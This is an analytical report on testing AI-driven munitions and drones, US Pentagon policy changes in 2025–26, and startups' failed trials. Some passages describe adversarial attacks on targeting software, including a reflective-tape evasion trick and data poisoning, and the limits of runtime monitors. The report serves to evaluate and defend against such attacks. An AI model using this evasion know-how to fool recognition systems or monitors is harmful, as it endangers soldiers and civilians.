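When software follows written rules, engineers can read them and often work out where it will fail in a new situation. This is harder with a learning system, which gets its rules from examples. When conditions differ from those in its training data, a problem called distribution shift, the system may give a wrong answer with no sign that anything is unusual. Testers can look for such failures by using unfamiliar landscapes and vehicles, but they can only test the unfamiliar conditions they think of.

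An enemy makes this worse by searching for failures. Suppose 3,000 trials without a failure have shown that a munition's failure rate is below 0.1%. An enemy engineer then discovers that a strip of reflective tape on a turret makes the munition's software label a tank as a lorry. The munition will now miss every taped tank. The 3/*n* rule can't allow for this, because it applies only when failures are random and their rate stays the same.

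In adversarial testing, a team of specialists tries to defeat the weapon. The manual requires tests of evasion, which means fooling the software with altered inputs, and of data poisoning, which means corrupting the examples it learns from. The most useful result may be how much effort an attack took, because a trick that four engineers found in an afternoon should worry an army more than one that took them six months. If the team finds no trick, that is weaker evidence than 300 flights without a failure, because the real enemy may have more time, more people and a captured munition to study.

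### Swarms

A swarm can be in far more situations than a single munition. Fifty munitions form 1,225 pairs, and if each munition can be in any of ten states, the swarm has 10⁵⁰ possible states. Testing each munition separately can miss failures caused by how they interact. Suppose each munition leaves a target alone when another is closer to it. If their position data is slightly delayed, two munitions could each calculate that the other is closer, and neither would strike, even though both followed the rule correctly.

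The guidebook calls tests of combined parts necessary but not sufficient, because some behaviour appears only in complex real conditions. Testers can increase the size of a swarm gradually, from two to five to twenty, and the army can refuse to use a larger one than they have tested, but most combinations will still be untried.

Another protection is a runtime monitor, a separate program on board that blocks unsafe actions. It could stop any munition from striking outside a marked area. Because the monitor can be short and follow fixed rules, engineers can check it much more thoroughly than the AI. The guidebook would allow weaker evidence about the AI when a proven monitor is present. But a monitor that only checks coordinates can't distinguish a tank from a school bus inside the area.

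### An update every two weeks

Software updates are one of the startups' main advantages. In a keynote talk, DOT&E (2024) said that the side that could improve its software most quickly and reliably would have the advantage in future conflicts. Reliability is the difficult part, because each update makes earlier test results weaker evidence that the system works.

Suppose the company updates the munition every two weeks and the test range can run ten trial flights per working day. That allows 100 flights between updates and 2,600 a year. If every update made the old results worthless, even 100 flights without a failure could not show that the failure rate was below about 3%. Retesting each version with 300 flights would take 7,800 flights a year, three times the range's capacity.

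Testers could reach 300 flights by combining those of three successive versions. This works only if the updates didn't make the munition worse, which is what the testers are trying to find out.

A better approach is to separate the updates by what they change. The guidebook recommends code isolation, which keeps safety-critical software apart from the rest so that a change to one can't affect the other. Suppose 20 of the year's 26 updates change only menus and maps, and six retrain the recognition software. The 20 would need brief checks, while the six would need full retests totalling 1,800 flights, which is within the range's capacity.

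Each retest would still take six weeks, so if the enemy changed its camouflage every two weeks, the troops would always have outdated software. After 100 clean flights, the army might reasonably release a new version for the mode in which an operator approves each strike, accepting a bound of 3% for a month, provided the trials with troops had shown that operators catch most errors.

The second mode is much harder to test. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the range would have to fly 3,000 trials without a failure, which would take more than a year. By then the company would have retrained the software about six times. The army could use more ranges, keep an old version of the recognition software for this mode, or admit that it doesn't have the evidence it asked for.

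### What can testers safely shorten?

Automated regression tests can speed up much of the routine work by rerunning old tests on each new version overnight, to catch faults that an update has introduced or brought back. But testers have to look beyond the average score. Suppose the old version mislabelled 500 of 10,000 pictures and the new one mislabels 400. The new version may have corrected 250 old errors and added 150 new ones. If many of the new errors are mislabelled ambulances, the army should not install it.

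Simulations can replace some test flights once testers have checked them against real flights. The guidebook advises against expensive trials in conditions where everyone already knows the software will succeed easily or fail. Testers can also stop early when results are bad. A munition with a true failure rate of 1% would fail three or more times in its first 50 flights only about 1.4% of the time, so a company that sees three failures by then should return to development instead of completing the remaining 250 flights.

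Parallel testing saves calendar time without reducing the evidence. A developer's test flight can also serve as an operational test if soldiers, rather than the company's engineers, operate the munition. Five ranges could complete 3,000 flights in 60 working days, while one range would need 300 days. Using five ranges costs more, but it also tests the munition in more varied terrain and weather.

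Other parts of testing are much harder to speed up. A faster company still needs 300 independent trials to show an error rate below 1%. To test in snow, it has to wait for winter or travel. Soldiers may start to over-trust a system only after weeks of routine use, so a two-day trial with fresh, attentive soldiers would probably miss the problem. And specialists trying to defeat the software need enough time for their failure to be evidence that it is hard to defeat.

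The testers' private data also becomes a less reliable test the more it is used. Each time the testers tell the company how a new version scored, the developers learn a little about the hidden pictures, and after 26 updates they may have unintentionally fitted the software to those pictures. According to the manual, the private set should grow over time. Somebody therefore has to keep collecting and labelling new pictures, including ones of the enemy's latest camouflage, about as fast as the company retrains its software.

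## What has the US government changed in order to go faster?

Since May 2025 the Pentagon has halved its independent testing office, told officials to take more risk when they buy weapons, and loosened several controls on military AI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made most of these changes by memo, so they needed no vote in Congress, and a successor could reverse them the same way. A huge proposed increase in drone spending does need Congress's approval, which it had not given by early December 2026.

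| Date | Change | Check it removes or moves |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hegseth halves the staff of DOT&E | Independent oversight of operational tests |
| November 2025 | Procurement overhaul | Officials may give up some performance for earlier delivery |
| January 2026 | AI strategy | Internal approvals, and suppliers' limits on use |
| Spring 2026 | Request for nearly $54 billion for drones | Yearly control of the money by Congress |
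| September 2026 | Plan for an autonomous warfare command | Buying and testing move closer together |

### The testing office

In late May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The remaining staff would be 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work in the office, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision "reckless and damaging".

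The order did not abolish any test. By law, a major weapons programme still can't go beyond low-rate production until it has completed operational testing and DOT&E has reported on it. The armed services run the tests, while DOT&E approves the plans and writes its own assessment. With half the staff, DOT&E has less time to attend trials or to question a plan that leaves out snow and jamming, and a weak plan satisfies the law as long as DOT&E approves it.

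Toh and Ayoub point out that the Pentagon has also sharply cut its work assessing the risk of civilian harm. They think the two cuts make it harder to be confident that AI systems will work as promised without killing too many civilians. A smaller DOT&E also has to fill the gaps in its manual on testing AI.

Hegseth may be right that some of the office's work duplicated the services' own, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing the internal review. The cut probably matters most for large programmes such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, because many of the startups' smaller products would never have come under DOT&E's oversight.

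### The procurement overhaul

Hegseth announced a wider overhaul of weapons buying on 7 November 2025. He has called the old process "unacceptably slow". Under the new process, a portfolio acquisition executive takes charge of a group of related weapons and can move money between them, or accept lower performance to get them sooner. Officials should look for commercial products first, and may buy one that meets about 85% of the need if the company can improve it later.

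Hegseth's main argument was that the Pentagon should accept more acquisition risk to reduce operational risk. That means being more willing to waste money on a failed purchase so that troops are less likely to go into battle without the equipment they need.

Accepting acquisition risk to go faster makes sense when it is separate from operational risk. If the Pentagon pays for factory tools before a drone's design is final and the design then changes, taxpayers lose the money spent on the tools. But if it saves time by skipping the jamming trials, the soldiers who rely on the drone bear the risk. Officials could describe both decisions as accepting acquisition risk, although the second increases operational risk.

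According to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon announced in May 2026 that it would order at least 500 Blackbeard hypersonic missiles a year for two years once Castelion, the startup developing them, had completed testing and validation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said each missile would cost less than $500,000, compared with $50 million for the missiles the Pentagon buys today. The promised order helps Castelion finance a factory, but the Pentagon doesn't have to buy the missile if it fails testing.

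Some senators worry that officials won't always be so careful. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee supported multiyear contracts in principle but warned against using them for programmes that "lack design maturity or proven production ability". GAO found the same weakness in programmes on the existing fast-track route.

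### The January 2026 AI strategy

In January 2026 Hegseth signed a strategy meant to make the armed forces "AI-first". He wanted new commercial AI models available to the military within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a way to waive internal rules that no law requires. His list of possible obstacles included testing, certification, contracting and hiring.

His stated reason in the strategy was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what its users intend. The startups' argument about delay is now official policy, but it is much more convincing for a program that summarises maintenance reports than for software that chooses what to attack. A 30-day deadline would also be too short to retest such software thoroughly if the test range needed six weeks for each version.

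The same month, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which took over the Replicator drone initiative, opened a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's orders into instructions for a drone swarm. Toh and Ayoub report that one successful entry, led by Applied Intuition, would use an OpenAI model to translate spoken commands. Even if the model never chose a target, it could still mistranslate an order.

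The Defense Innovation Unit has also removed its 2021 responsible AI guidelines. Under them, officials and companies were supposed to answer some basic questions before building a system, such as how they would measure success, who the system might harm, and how they would return to an earlier version if it failed. The guidelines had limited force, and the unit found in a 2022 review that vendors often left out important details. But the questions took little effort to answer, and a tester would have to ask most of them anyway, so removing them saves little time unless companies treated the answers as a long approval process.

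### The dispute with Anthropic

Under the January strategy, the Pentagon also wants AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused. It wanted assurances in its contract that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. President Trump then tried to ban Claude across the federal government, and Hegseth moved to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems. Anthropic sued, according to an Associated Press article in Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

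Michael defended the Pentagon's position at the Senate hearing in May 2026. He said Anthropic had questioned whether the military had used its software appropriately in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, and that this suggested the company was not a reliable partner. He also said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management, directing interceptions and developing weapons, a much broader set of restrictions than the two Anthropic says it wanted. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted all lawful uses, which Michael took as evidence that the Pentagon's terms were reasonable.

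The Pentagon has a fair point that an army can't plan an operation around software if the supplier may object halfway through. But "lawful" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because no US law bans them as such and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on them. Elissa Slotkin, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, objected on practical grounds. All the services were using Anthropic's software, and she couldn't understand why the Pentagon had picked a fight with the company while trying to beat China.

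The services had about two months from that hearing to stop using Claude. Soon afterwards, news reports said that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had overruled the Pentagon in the case of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The agency's revised contract leaves out the "any lawful use" wording and restricts the use of Anthropic's tools on data about American citizens. So by mid-2026 the agency had accepted at least one of the limits behind the dispute, even though another part of the government was treating Anthropic as a security risk.

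A supplier that keeps restrictions on how its product is used risks losing far more than one contract, because the designation can also drive away other government customers. Anthropic was able to resist because it sells mostly to civilians and the government badly wanted its product. A young drone company that gets nearly all its revenue from the Pentagon would find it much harder to refuse a use it considered unsafe.

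### The Drone Dominance trials

The Drone Dominance Program, which started in 2025, is the most promising change for buying weapons quickly with evidence that they work. Companies bring cheap attack drones to an army base, military operators test them for a few weeks, and the best performers get orders. The Pentagon hopes to buy more than 200,000 drones this way by 2027. Brian Schimpf, the chief executive of Anduril, asked Congress for this kind of competition in 2023.

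The Pentagon calls each trial a Gauntlet. The first, at Fort Benning in Georgia, led to orders for about 30,000 drones. In the second, at Fort Carson in Colorado, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The models competed in either long-range strikes, where Perennial Autonomy came first, or close-quarters fighting, where Neros did. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the leading companies.

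Officials said that all 11 models tested at long distance in the second Gauntlet reached 15 kilometres, while only 24% of drones reached 10 kilometres in the first. This is encouraging, but the two figures may not be comparable, because the first Gauntlet's figure may include drones not designed for long range.

Each model flew about 81 sorties on average. By the method in the previous section, even a model that flew 81 without a failure could have a true failure rate of nearly 4%. The rate could be higher if the flights were alike, which is likely since they all took place at one base within a few weeks. That may be good enough for a cheap drone with a pilot, since losing a few in every hundred costs the army little.

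A Gauntlet is a good test of how far a drone flies and whether soldiers can use it, but it can't show how the drone performs in winter after six months in damp storage, or whether the factory can maintain quality over ten thousand drones. The results Harper reports also don't include how often the drones hit the wrong target or how many failed under jamming.

Companies will build drones to score well in the trial, so later rounds could lead to better drones, for instance by adding harder jamming and vehicles that soldiers must not hit. The third Gauntlet should begin about six months after the second, which gives companies time to fix faults. The Pentagon added a contest for bomber drones between the two.

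### Which weapons does Directive 3000.09 cover?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't ban them but requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each strike. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must also approve some weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

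| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that waits for an operator to approve each strike | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Missile that a pilot fires at a radar and that then homes in on it | No | The pilot selected the target |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew supervises | No | Exception for defence against fast attacks |
| Loitering munition that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Yes, twice | Autonomous, and outside the exceptions |

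Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive in 2023, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries had used autonomous systems such as the Phalanx gun since the early 1980s. He also pointed out that nobody supervises the radar-seeking missile after launch, even though the radar might be on top of a school. So a weapon exempt from senior review isn't necessarily safer than one that needs it.

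The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. Congress has required the Pentagon to report such waivers, and a separate law requires it to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. The Pentagon can still grant waivers and change the directive, but these rules make it harder to do so without Congress knowing.

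The 2023 revision also changed what testing has to achieve. The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected against a realistic enemy, while the 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. The new wording is more accurate, because no number of trials can rule out failure. But the directive gives no figure for "sufficient", so one official might accept 20 strikes without a failure while another might want 3,000.

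### Will the Pentagon rewrite the directive?

Joni Ernst, the Republican who chaired the May 2026 hearing, told Michael that the Pentagon was adding AI targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". He replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating" because of what adversaries could now do and what the military had learned in Iran. He wanted different rules for different levels of risk, and expected the rules to change more often than in the past.

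One of his examples was a space-based interceptor for Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. It would have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile released decoys. A person would have very little time to decide, which makes a strong case for autonomy. That reasoning doesn't apply well to a drone looking for vehicles on a road, where there is often more time and civilians may be driving past.

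On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered an updated directive to account for AI's growing abilities. In his memo, he also told the Pentagon to make sure AI systems "respect the chain of command". No new version seems to have appeared by early December. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them, because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

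A revised Pentagon guide to choosing targets suggests where policy may be heading. The Pentagon approved it in April 2026 but didn't publish it. Bloomberg reporters saw a copy, and NDTV carried their account in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war might require completely autonomous systems. The guide also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any.

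An official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, and that a human is "always in the loop" for critical decisions. The official was describing current practice and the new chapter is about the future, so both accounts could be accurate. But the official's promise is stricter than Directive 3000.09, and the Pentagon could make it binding by writing it into the new version of the directive.

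### How much money did Congress approve for drones?

For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested nearly $54 billion for DAWG, up from $225.9 million the year before. This increase of more than 230-fold exaggerates the change, because the earlier figure was for one small office. The new request covered all the department's uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance, according to a Pentagon official cited in Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*.

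DAWG would also have up to five years to spend the money. That would be about $11 billion a year, or $27 billion a year if it used an option to spend everything in two years. The Pentagon had requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. The two requests don't cover exactly the same things, but the real increase is clearly much smaller than the headline increase. The official said that DAWG would spend more in the early years than later, to keep production lines open without buying too many drones.

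The Pentagon put $53.6 billion of this into a separate $350 billion package that it wanted Congress to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. It argued that this would give it more flexibility for large, one-time investments. House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. They wanted regular purchases to go through the yearly budget.

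By late November the package looked very unlikely to pass. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for it, Defense Daily reported.

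In their bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, Senate appropriators proposed an additional $3 billion for DAWG, less than 6% of what the Pentagon wanted through reconciliation. The money is part of $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, which the senators spread across the armed services. The Vanguard USA reported in *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) that the government was running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December, so Congress had not settled how much DAWG would get for 2027.

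The senators objected to one-time money on practical grounds. Congress had passed an earlier reconciliation law quickly, but almost a year later the Pentagon had committed only half of the defence money in it. The senators also argued that companies invest in factories when they expect orders every year. If the senators are right, a smaller but regular budget might produce more drones in the long run than a larger one-time payment.

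### Faster approval for weapons that stop drones

A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 shows how the Pentagon could save time without doing less testing. It covers defences against enemy drones, such as jammers and interceptors. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists the main rules:

- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a significant change creates new risk.
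- Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of getting the information they need.
- Officials must give interim or time-limited approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable.
- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.
- Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

The first rule removes duplicated work, and the last makes it easier to see who is causing a delay. The fourth is fair as long as officials consider both risks, but the pressure favours approval because an official has to explain a rejection and may not have to explain an approval. Ten days is probably enough for a lawyer to review a simple jammer, but it could be too short for software that chooses what to shoot down over a city.

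Sharing approvals also makes the first review more important. If the Army misses a fault in a jammer and the other services rely on its paperwork, their jammers will have it too.

### The autonomous warfare command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in normal use. He said "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The command would help all the services buy and use drones and robots, and he wanted it to have some of the powers of a separate service. Three months earlier he had put DAWG, the Defense Innovation Unit and the counter-drone task force under one manager, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

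Owen West, who had been running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare the command. They want operators, engineers and companies to work together in short cycles, and they want funding to be closer to frontline units. Hegseth said the systems would be tested in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, and the results would determine which ones to expand.

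Combat tests a weapon against a real enemy trying to defeat it, which no range can do, but it is a poor first test. Commanders can't repeat a battle with one condition changed, and they may never learn why a drone disappeared or what it hit. Testing in combat also exposes the soldiers who depend on the drone, and any civilians nearby, to the risk that it fails. Exercises avoid most of these problems, which makes them a better first test.

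West and Strasiser seem aware of the danger. "Urgency does not excuse imprecision", they wrote to companies in October, according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*. They said the military would expand or cut systems based on how they performed in competitions, exercises and combat. They still have to decide how much evidence is enough and who will collect it.

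*Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, in the National Law Review, describes a bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee that would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests. The Army and Air Force already have their own test agencies, so this would not be unusual in itself. But one commander would be responsible both for getting drones into service quickly and for finding reasons to delay them, which could make the tests less independent. Responsibilities overlap in a similar way at the top of the Pentagon, where the manager for uncrewed systems reports to the deputy defence secretary, who can also waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon.

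The command does not exist yet. In a memo of 30 November, West and Strasiser set a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating and planned to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Vincent reports that a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the National Law Review, the president can create one himself and notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm the commander either way, and the special powers over budgets and buying may need a new law. If Congress doesn't pass one, West and Strasiser wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

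At the same event in September, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that will identify gaps in American capabilities and propose solutions. Its three leaders are Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey of Anduril, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Luckey understands the technology better than most officials, but his company could profit from almost any gap the study finds in drones or battlefield software. Their report is due on 28 January 2027.

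## Are the startups' failed tests a warning or normal development?

Between January 2025 and July 2026, products from Anduril and several other companies failed in trials and exercises run by the US armed forces. Boats stopped in the water, drones crashed, and an Army official judged a command network too insecure to trust. Critics see a pattern of companies selling weapons that aren't ready. Anduril says engineers build good weapons by failing often.

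### Anduril's case for failing often

The Wall Street Journal and Reuters both reported on Anduril's failures in late November 2025. The company replied in a blog post, "We do fail… a lot". It said its method was to move fast, test constantly and fail often, and accepted that this made its critics' job easier. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the post also said that more than 200 Anduril engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and accused reporters of picking out a handful of bad ones. The company compared these to an explosion of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, which looks terrible on video but teaches the engineers something.

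Hart, who has written a book with Palantir's Shyam Sankar, also defended Anduril. He argued that an explosion on the test range is better than one on the battlefield, and that testing to failure helped America build better weapons than the Soviet Union during the Cold War. A reporter wrote in Semafor's *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty* that if test failures were the worst charge against Anduril, it was "doing very well".

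The basic argument is sound. An engineer who raises the power of a jammer until a drone loses its link wants the drone to fail, because that is how she finds its limit. A company with no failures may simply be running easy tests. But the argument only works under four conditions:

- **Contained:** the failure doesn't endanger people who had no part in the test or no protection from it.
- **Recorded:** somebody keeps the data needed to find the cause.
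- **Shown to the buyer:** the armed forces learn about the failure, including any foreign customer that owns the same product.
- **Corrected before fielding:** the company fixes the fault, and a new test confirms the fix, before troops depend on the product.

The public record allows only a rough judgement of each case:

| Failure | Contained | Recorded | Shown to the buyer | Corrected before fielding |
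|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice boats, May 2025 | Partly | Yes | Yes, but sailors said Anduril misled them | Anduril says so |
| Other Navy boats, mid-2025 | No | Yes, at least on video for one | Yes | Unknown |
| Fury engine, August 2025 | Yes | Unknown | Probably | Probably |
| Anvil fire, August 2025 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Altius crashes, November 2025 | Apparently | Yes | Yes, to the US Air Force | No, already in service |
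| Ghost X crash, January 2025 | Barely | Yes | Yes | No, already in service |
| Army network, September 2025 | Apparently | Yes | Yes | Mostly, the Army says |
| Bolt-M overheating, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Work was continuing |

These cases became public, usually because somebody leaked a document or a video, so they are weak evidence of how often the products fail. Anduril suspected that the critical articles shared the same sources. The crashes happened even if a rival supplied the information, but a rival would have had no reason to pass on the successes.

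### The drone boats

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 uncrewed boats in an exercise. More than a dozen boats running Lattice, Anduril's software platform, failed to follow instructions and automatically idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The stopped boats became a hazard to other vessels. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a critical blog post.

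The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But in a routine follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril of safety and security violations and of misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software's configuration was immediately corrected and checked. Anduril replied that it had fixed a software fault before testing resumed, and said large exercises are the right place to discover that systems built on different assumptions don't work together.

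That fairly describes the purpose of such an exercise. The accusation that Anduril gave the Navy bad guidance is more serious than the fault itself, because sailors who have wrong information about a boat can't plan safely around it. The published passage doesn't include what the company told them, which matters because an overconfident promise before the exercise would be much worse than muddled technical advice given overnight.

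Idling may also have been a deliberate precaution. A boat that stops when it can't accept an order is usually safer than one that keeps going, but in a crowded exercise other boats can run into it.

Two months later, two other companies' boats collided in a test off California. One uncrewed boat had stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies the other, Reuters reported in August 2025 after obtaining videos of the collision. A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

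A person with direct knowledge of both accidents blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had bought technology for the tests, then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Nobody has publicly shown that its software caused either accident.

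L3Harris is a large, established contractor, so the startups can't be blamed for all of the boat programme's troubles. The Navy had also been optimistic. In April 2025 its office for uncrewed vessels called a demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's boats "a major step forward". By August that office was under review, and the Navy had dismissed the admiral in charge after an inspector general substantiated a complaint against him.

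The capsizing is the clearest failure of containment among these cases, because a person was in a boat attached to a machine that could accelerate without warning. Engineers can usually prevent this danger cheaply, for example by physically disconnecting the engine before a tow.

### The Fury engine and the Anvil fire

In August 2025 a mechanical problem damaged the engine of an Anduril Fury, a jet also called the FQ-44, before a planned Air Force test flight in California. This seems to be an ordinary development failure. The jet carries no pilot, the damage happened before the flight, and the aircraft flew for the first time about two months later. Anduril therefore probably corrected the problem, although a first flight doesn't prove that the engine will last for years.

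The same month, one of Anduril's Anvil interceptors, small drones that stop other drones by ramming them, crashed in Oregon and started a fire that burned 22 acres. Keegan's short Sherwood News item, *WSJ*, places the fire at a California airport, but it probably combines two August incidents. The Daily Upside reports them separately, with the engine damage in California and the fire in Oregon.

Twenty-two acres is about 17 American football fields, so the crash clearly wasn't contained. The fire could have started in a battery or in dry grass that touched something hot. Without a published cause, it's impossible to say whether changing the drone or using a wetter test site would have prevented it. A company that expects its drones to crash should plan for fires, especially if it follows the doctrine of failing often, because more tests will mean more crashes.

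### Altius and Ghost X

In November 2025 an aircraft over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida released an Altius, one of Anduril's tube-launched drones, to test whether it could fly and carry out surveillance. It nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. Shortly afterwards a second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test. Both accounts come from an Air Force test summary cited in Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed that the demonstration had taken place but didn't comment on the result.

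Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, called the incidents isolated examples among hundreds of tests. The blog post described an Altius trial in which engineers noticed that a software fault made the launch tube recoil dangerously. They paused the demonstration and fixed the fault, and the drone flew two days later. The engineers responded appropriately, but this example doesn't explain why two drones crashed.

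Altius is a harder case for Anduril because it was not a prototype. The company called it battle-ready, had been sending it to Ukraine since 2023, and delivered 131 drones to Taiwan in 2025. Taiwan's army declined to discuss their performance. If the Eglin fault also affects those drones, Anduril found it after customers had received them. But it may not, because Altius comes in several versions that launch from the ground, the air or the sea. A fault in a new air-launch system would be little evidence of a problem in a drone launched from a tube on a lorry. Anduril could clear this up by saying which version crashed and whether older ones share the faulty part.

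On the day of the demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million. Officials had almost certainly settled the terms before the crashes, so the purchase was probably less careless than it looks, but it didn't depend on the test.

Altius has also succeeded in tests. In September 2023, an Altius-700M with a live warhead directly hit several targets at Dugway in Utah, including a mock air-defence missile system, according to the company's account in C4ISRNet's *Anduril attack drone deemed accurate and effective in Dugway trials* (2024). The U.S. Army itself reported a successful launch of an Altius 700 from an Apache helicopter at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. These results make it less likely that the whole Altius family is unsound, but two successes and two crashes are too few to establish how often the drones fail.

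Anduril's Ghost X, a small reconnaissance helicopter drone, crashed in January 2025 during a US Army exercise at Hohenfels, Germany. A video that Reuters verified shows it spinning out of control and coming down near soldiers. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but that may have been luck. Anduril blamed a rotor problem. It said it had found the cause and tested a fix, and that soldiers then flew the drone successfully in the same exercise.

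The Army's account is mostly favourable. A spokesman for the 10th Mountain Division said the Ghost X had performed strongly in cold, hot and high places, although units wanted better power management in extreme cold. Anduril reports that one of the division's brigades flew it for more than 200 hours over nearly 400 sorties, or about half an hour per sortie. It also claims that the brigade performed "300 percent more effectively" against the opposing force than units without the drone. Chomsky does not define that measure. If the other units had no comparable drone, the figure may mainly reflect the benefit of having any drone.

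The previous Ghost model had struggled with Russian jamming, and Anduril had sent the redesigned Ghost X to Ukraine in December 2023, before the crash. So the rotor problem, like the Altius crashes, appeared in a product already in use. Armies often find faults in old weapons too and then fix the whole fleet, but they can do that only if the company tells every customer.

### What 2,000 flight hours can't show

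Prior also said that Altius had flown "more than 2,000 hours" in tests, demonstrations and deployments. This suggests that Anduril has used the drone a good deal, but it doesn't show how often the drone fails. Anduril hasn't published the number of attempts or failures, and Reuters couldn't find out how many Altius test flights had failed.

If the total is exactly 2,000 hours, Altius could have made 2,000 flights averaging one hour each or 500 averaging four hours.

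| Failures in 2,000 hours | Hours per failure | Share of one-hour flights that failed | Share of four-hour flights that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 100 | 1% | 4% |
| 200 | 10 | 10% | 40% |

Every row is consistent with Anduril's statement. With two failures, the drone would be very reliable for a cheap weapon, while with 200, many armies would refuse to buy it. We can't tell from the two known crashes which row is closest to the truth, because nobody outside the company and its customers knows how many others there were.

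Flight hours are also a poor measure of testing for this kind of drone. Launching is dangerous, and a drone launches once whether it flies for ten minutes or four hours. Long, calm flights could therefore add hundreds of hours while testing the launcher very little. An Altius carrying a warhead also has to find and hit its target, but a three-hour flight that ended with a strike on the wrong vehicle would still add three hours to the total.

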